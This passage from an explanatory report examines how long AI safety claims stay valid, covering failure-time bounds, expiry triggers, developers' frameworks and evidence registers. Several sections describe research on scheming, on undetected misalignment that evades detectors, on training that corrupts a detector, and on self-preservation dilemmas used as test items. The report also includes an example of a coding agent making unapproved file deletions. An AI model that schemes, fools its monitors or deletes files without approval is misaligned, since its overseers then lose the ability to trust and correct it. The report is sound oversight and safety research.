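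A further problem for large language models is that the learning rate changes during training, which kept *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) from applying Kramers' law directly. Farid reports that nobody has measured which escape law holds when language models are pretrained. A model might also leave a valley without losing a safety property, such as its refusals.

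### A bound for a fixed number of steps

Control engineers often want to show only that the risk stays below a limit for a certain time. They look for a function V that gives every state a danger score and meets these conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, V rises by at most c on average in the next step.

If V₀ is the score at the start, then

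chance of failure by step T ≤ V₀ + cT

We can see why by freezing each run's score at its first failure. The average score at step T is then at most V₀ + cT. Every failed run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the share of runs that have failed can't exceed the average score.

With V₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the chance of failure by step 400 is at most 0.01 + 400 × 0.0001 = 0.05, or 5%. The bound reaches 100% at step 9,900 and is useless from then on.

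For a Markov chain, the mean first-passage times give a suitable score. In the three-state example, let V = 1 − m/1,120, where m is the mean time to failure from the current state. The score is 0 for a safe agent, 0.089 for a strained one and 1 for a failed one. On average, each step reduces the expected time remaining by one and so raises the score by 1/1,120.

| Steps | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Exact chance |
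|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 59% |

The bound is close to the exact value while the risk is low, which is the range that matters for most safety claims.

An older form of this method requires that the average score never rise, and it limits the risk for all time. *Reachability Verification for Stochastic Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) explains that this condition can be too restrictive. The older form can't help with the three-state agent, whose score would have to start at 1 or higher because the agent is certain to fail eventually. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) instead allows the average score to rise by up to c per step and searches for a function that gives the tightest possible bound. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019)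 covers both conditions as special cases and also designs controllers that keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit.

### What stands in the way for language models

Nobody appears to have used these methods to calculate how long a deployed language model will keep a safety property and then checked the answer against real failures. One difficulty is choosing the states. A language model's state is its entire context, which grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state. A tester has to group contexts into a manageable number of states, and the groups may hide important differences. If an agent recovers easily from its first strained spell but not from its fifth, a chain fitted to early spells will overestimate how long the safety property lasts. Comparing recovery rates after different histories would reveal this.

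*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes an attempt to build such a chain. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the task, such as whether a backup exists. Ten facts would give at most 1,024 states. The method uses ordinary logs to calculate an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm before the task ends, and a filter restricts the agent's actions to keep the risk below a chosen ceiling. The guarantee applies to any model that works through the filter. The tests used a filter built from a scripted agent's logs, first with that agent and then with three open-weight language models. The calculated limit may be wrong if the risk also depends on something the engineer left out.

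Rare transitions are also hard to estimate. Suppose a tester sees three failures in 60 steps spent in the strained state. The estimated chance of failure is 5% a step, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Even if the tester knows the other probabilities exactly, that interval gives a mean time to failure between about 470 and 5,000 steps.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) addresses a harder version of this problem for underwater robots. A catastrophic transition might have a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and engineers would normally redesign the robot after seeing one, which makes the old data obsolete. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities of common transitions from mission data and used conservative Bayesian inference for the catastrophic ones. AI developers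 have the same problem if they retrain a model after each serious failure, because data from the old model may no longer apply.

Finding V is easier when engineers have equations for how a system moves, because a computer can then search for a suitable polynomial. Language models have no equations simple enough for this. A developer could train a second network to produce a danger score, but would still have to show that the score rises by at most c on average from every safe context, including those that have never been tested.

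*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) uses a simpler bound for conversations, multiplying the chances of staying safe in each turn as a survival function does. For every turn, it uses the lowest chance of staying safe for any combination of safe state and user message, within set limits on what the user writes. The average chance measured in tests can be much higher than this worst case.

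Kramers' law has a closer match in language models, which sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage, although here users want the model to escape. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score, and a setting called the temperature determines how often it picks a lower-scoring one. If the best alternative scores Δ below the token that continues the loop, its probability relative to that token is exp(−Δ/T), so Δ acts as the barrier and the temperature T as the noise. Farid tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The barriers estimated from escape probabilities typically differed from the measured score gaps by 6–7%.

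The barrier also grew as the loop continued. In GPT-2 the median gap was 0.36 in the second repetition and 2.33 in the sixth, and it typically levelled off at about 4.2. At a temperature of 0.5, with one possible exit per repetition, a gap of 4.2 gives about a 1 in 4,400 chance of escape in each repetition. An escape time forecast from the first few repetitions would therefore be far too short.

Safe behaviour is harder to treat this way because a loop repeats one string of tokens, whereas an agent can follow a rule in many ways. Farid suggests measuring how long text stays coherent at different temperatures to find out whether coherence is a metastable state. A tester could run the same experiment on a safety rule, using failures at high temperatures to estimate how long the rule would hold at a normal one. The usable range of temperatures may be narrow, though. GPT-2 wrote coherent text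 in 82% of runs at a temperature of 0.8 but in fewer than 25% at 0.9, and a model that writes nonsense may break rules for different reasons than one that works normally.

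## Setting an expiry date and renewing the claim

A tester who has bounded a failure rate or calculated an escape time still has to decide how long others may rely on the result. Six outside reviewers considered this question when they assessed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). DeepMind reasoned that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on stand-in tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

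*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* highlights a rule in the model's documentation. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the critical level. The result therefore covers models that did not exist at the time of the tests.

The safety argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers' main concern about how long it will hold is that DeepMind is working to improve those abilities. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, and so do some of the abilities behind stealth and deception. The reviewers recommend stating in the argument what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

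An alert threshold protects only if progress between tests is slow enough. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, the critical level is 80, and tests happen every six months. If a model scores just under 60 and its successors gain three points a month, they reach about 78 by the next test. At five points a month, they reach the critical level after four months, two months before the next test.

Developers have had trouble making such forecasts. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it could not yet predict these buffers with confidence, according to the published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that this level of capability was becoming harder to rule out. That August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests on a forthcoming model that it could not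 rule out critical hacking abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026).

DeepMind's argument could also expire early if severe harm requires less stealth than the argument assumes. The reviewers cite a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any attempt at concealment.

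### Dates, exposure and triggers

A safety claim can expire on a calendar date, after a certain amount of use, or when a particular event happens. A date is easy to check, and it limits the damage from unnoticed changes, such as a new attack technique. But it doesn't reflect how heavily people use the system.

An exposure limit ends the claim after a set number of turns, tokens or sessions. It suits risks that build up with use, and software can enforce it. Its main weakness is that the claim can't expire while the system is idle, even though the world around it changes.

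An invalidation trigger, such as a new tool or a model update, ends the claim at once. This is the most direct response to a sudden change, but it works only if the operator knows the event has happened. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The operator of such an application can send the model a small, fixed set of prompts every day and treat a clear change in its answers as a trigger. This check will miss some changes, so the claim still needs an expiry date. The safest rule is to set all three limits and end the claim at whichever comes first.

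### What the developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version current in December) combines dates and triggers. The company commits to publishing a report on catastrophic risks from its models "every 3-6 months". Each report describes the models as they stood at most 30 days before publication, so the information can be about seven months old when the next report appears.

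Two events require a separate analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The other is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis. These requirements matter because a recent report may be of little use for judging a larger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

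Anthropic has set its testing interval partly by how long good testing takes. An earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a sensible way to schedule tests, but it isn't evidence that results stay valid for six months.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties assessments mainly to events rather than dates. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, with an exception for some low-risk releases. It reassesses a later version if the model is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. It may test more often if progress is using up the safety buffer. Google will also assess misalignment risk periodically once a model passes a set level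 of stealth and situational awareness, but the framework gives no interval. The only fixed interval is for reviewing the framework itself, which Google does "at least once a year".

A trigger based on capability can miss a loss of safety. If an update weakened a model's refusals without making the model more capable, the update would not meet Google's condition for a new capability assessment. Google would have to find the problem another way, such as through its monitoring after release, which can also lead it to revise a safety case.

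OpenAI plans to run cheap, scalable evaluations and, less often, more rigorous "Deep Dives" under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A claim that a model lacks some ability can therefore fail when somebody finds a better way to prompt the model, even if the model hasn't changed. Legal duties now apply as well, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

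### A register that links evidence to changes

These frameworks decide when to look at a whole model again. An operator who changes one tool or one line of a prompt needs a finer rule, because repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. *R-BED*, published in November 2026, proposes a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. The entry contains the claim that the evidence supports, the exact configuration tested, a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the operator looks up the response:

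| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for retesting can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, but it can support an existing permission until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider. Permission to run the system can't outlast the hard expiry date of the evidence behind it.

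Suppose a separate server enforces a refund agent's spending limit, regardless of what the model writes. Evidence that the server blocks refunds above the limit could remain valid after a major model update, because it may not depend on the model. The update would invalidate evidence that the agent itself declines such refunds, because that behavior depends on the model.

The table can fail if many small changes add up. In the earlier example of slow drift, refusals fell from 99% to 95% over twenty updates. If those updates were patches, each would require only a review. *R-BED* leaves this problem open but advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change.

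Operators may also misjudge the size of a change. In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, one round of training on harmless code made Llama-3-8B about five times as likely to comply with harmful requests, yet an operator might consider such training a minor update. The responses in the table are illustrative defaults, and nobody has yet tested whether the register improves decisions.

### Aviation's rules for requalification

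Aviation has used graded rules of this kind for software tools that help to certify aircraft. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases under the standard DO-330:

- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, the earlier qualification still counts.
- If only the environment has changed, the qualification still counts provided that the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
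- If the tool has changed, the applicant has to requalify it, after analysing which parts of the earlier evidence remain valid.

A tool must be requalified after any change that affects how its output supports the certification, even a one-line change. A large change that doesn't affect this requires no requalification. The qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. Under Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, by contrast, the company itself judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new analysis.

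Zietsman describes how the US Food and Drug Administration has manufacturers specify in advance how a medical learning algorithm may change and what performance would require a new submission. An AI developer could likewise publish its triggers for renewing a safety claim before it knows which updates will meet them.

The aviation rules don't transfer directly to language models, because engineers can trace ordinary code to its requirements, whereas the link between a model's training and its behaviour is statistical. Zietsman therefore applies the rules to the documents that govern an AI agent, such as its system prompt, rather than to the agent itself. An operator would usually have to test an agent in a new environment to show that it is equally safe there.

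### Measuring how fast evidence goes out of date

*The AI Evaluability Gap* proposes basing the time between certifications on an "empirically estimated decay rate" instead of the calendar. Evidence might then last for years for a stable classifier but only weeks for an agent in a fast-changing market. But the paper doesn't measure a rate, and it notes that real decay often comes in jumps.

A developer could estimate such a rate by repeating old tests. Suppose a company has 50 safety claims that all passed four weeks ago, and 4 of them fail when it retests them. If claims fail at a constant rate, that rate is about 2.1% a week, and a tenth of the claims will have failed after about five weeks. But with only four failures, the 95% interval for that five-week estimate runs from about 2 to 19 weeks. The company would need many more claims, or several rounds of retesting, to set a useful expiry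 date.

The closest existing measurements are of safety properties rather than evidence. With SafeAnchor, for example, Guo and colleagues saw a model's safety score fall by about two points per update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the order of updates alone can change how much safety a model loses, so such a rate may not apply elsewhere.

### Renewing the evidence and renewing the property

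When a claim expires, a developer can test the system again or change it to restore the safe behaviour. A retest provides newer evidence but doesn't change the system. If a model's refusals are slowly weakening, passing a retest shows that they are still above the required level, but they continue to weaken at the same pace.

Starting a new session can restore the behaviour if the problem is in the agent's context, such as accumulated mistakes. It doesn't remove harmful notes from persistent memory. It also doesn't help if the hazard is constant, because 1,000 turns are then equally risky in one session or in ten. An operator therefore needs evidence that the hazard rises during a session before relying on new sessions to reduce it.

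Copying the rules back into the context after each summary addresses a different cause, the loss of instructions. Retraining, perhaps with a replay of safety examples, can restore behaviour that has been lost from the weights, but it creates a new model to which the old results may not apply. *R-BED* treats every such repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence. After OpenAI retrained its long-running model, it gathered new evidence by replaying earlier failures before restoring access.

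### Whether repeated correction can hide drift

A developer that keeps fixing unsafe behaviour might gradually be left with the unsafe behaviour its tests can't find. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal called this possibility the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers use fixed, imperfect tests to select for apparent alignment.

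Suppose a company runs 1,000 well-behaved agents, and each month 10% of those still behaving well become misaligned. Its detectors catch nine out of ten of these, and the company corrects them. The rest stay misaligned and undetected.

| Month | Agents caught and corrected that month | Agents with undetected drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 12 | 81 | 114 |
| 60 | 50 | 453 |

The number of detected cases falls by almost half in five years, so the agents appear to be getting safer even though nearly half of them have drifted. The calculation assumes that the detectors never improve and that hidden drift never reverses.

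Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easy their drift was to detect. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the starting population included fewer agents that rarely drifted, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

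They also built a four-number model of training against a detector. Each correction improved the simulated system's alignment but made the detector slightly less reliable, until the detector rated a badly misaligned system as fully aligned. Adding a large enough penalty for distorting the detector prevented this. A real model might face such a penalty if the detector relied on internal representations that the model also needed for its work.

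Clymer and colleagues raise several objections to their own hypothesis. Hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific condition, so random changes should disrupt it too. Drift would favour it only if there are many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, which nobody has tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Detectors may also improve faster than drift produces misalignment that evades them.

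Their own experiment was inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models and tested them on dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but could still apply to more powerful ones.

Even if the hypothesis is wrong, developers can easily guard against the problem by keeping some tests separate from the repair process. If a team adjusts a model until it passes a test, passing that test is weak evidence that the repair worked. Passing a test that wasn't used in the repair is better evidence, but only until the team uses its results to guide further repairs.

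### A worked claim for a coding agent

Suppose a company updates its coding agent every Monday and wants to limit unapproved deletions of files. Before releasing this week's version, the safety team runs 300 sessions of 100 turns each, on tasks sampled from recent use. It finds no unapproved deletions, so by the rule of three the failure rate is below 1% per session. The team can then make this claim:

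> For this week's version, with the listed tools and permissions and the current mix of tasks, the probability of an unapproved deletion in a session of up to 100 turns is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The claim expires at the next update, at any listed trigger or after seven days, whichever comes first.

The triggers include any confirmed unapproved deletion, a new type of task that makes up more than 5% of sessions, and any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or summarising software. The software ends every session at turn 100. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the test sessions have to start with realistic notes, because a new session won't clear them.

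| Part of the claim | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unapproved deletion | The team's choice |
| Clock | Turns within a session | Assumption that risk builds up with turns |
| Tested range | Turns 1 to 100 | Data |
| Failures | 0 in 300 sessions | Data, assuming that the checker misses no deletions |
| Bound | Below 1% per session | Calculated from the data, assuming that sessions are independent and resemble real use |
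| Session limit | 100 turns | Data, since no test went further |
| New-task trigger | 5% of sessions | The team's judgement |
| Expiry | Seven days or the next update | The update schedule, assuming that no change goes unnoticed before then |

The seven days do not measure how long the agent stays safe. If the company skipped an update, the team would have no data on whether the claim would fail on the eighth day or hold for a month.

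The bound also applies to each session rather than to the whole company. If programmers run 2,000 sessions a week, the team would need about 6,000 clean test sessions to show that unapproved deletions should be expected in at most one session a week.

If the team combines results from several weeks, it gets a limit only on the average failure rate of the versions tested. Twelve versions with 300 clean sessions each give 3,600 clean sessions, which limit that average to about 0.08%. The newest version could still have a failure rate of almost 1% if the other eleven had failure rates of zero. Applying the lower figure to the newest version requires assuming that the updates did not affect deletions.

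Repeated attempts to renew the claim can also weaken it. Suppose a version fails the test, and the team keeps making small fixes and running 300 new sessions until one batch is clean. If the fixes do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, each batch has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten batches passes is about 40%. The team can prevent this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and making each batch larger to compensate. With up to five attempts, each batch would need 459 clean sessions instead of 300 to keep overall confidence at 95%.
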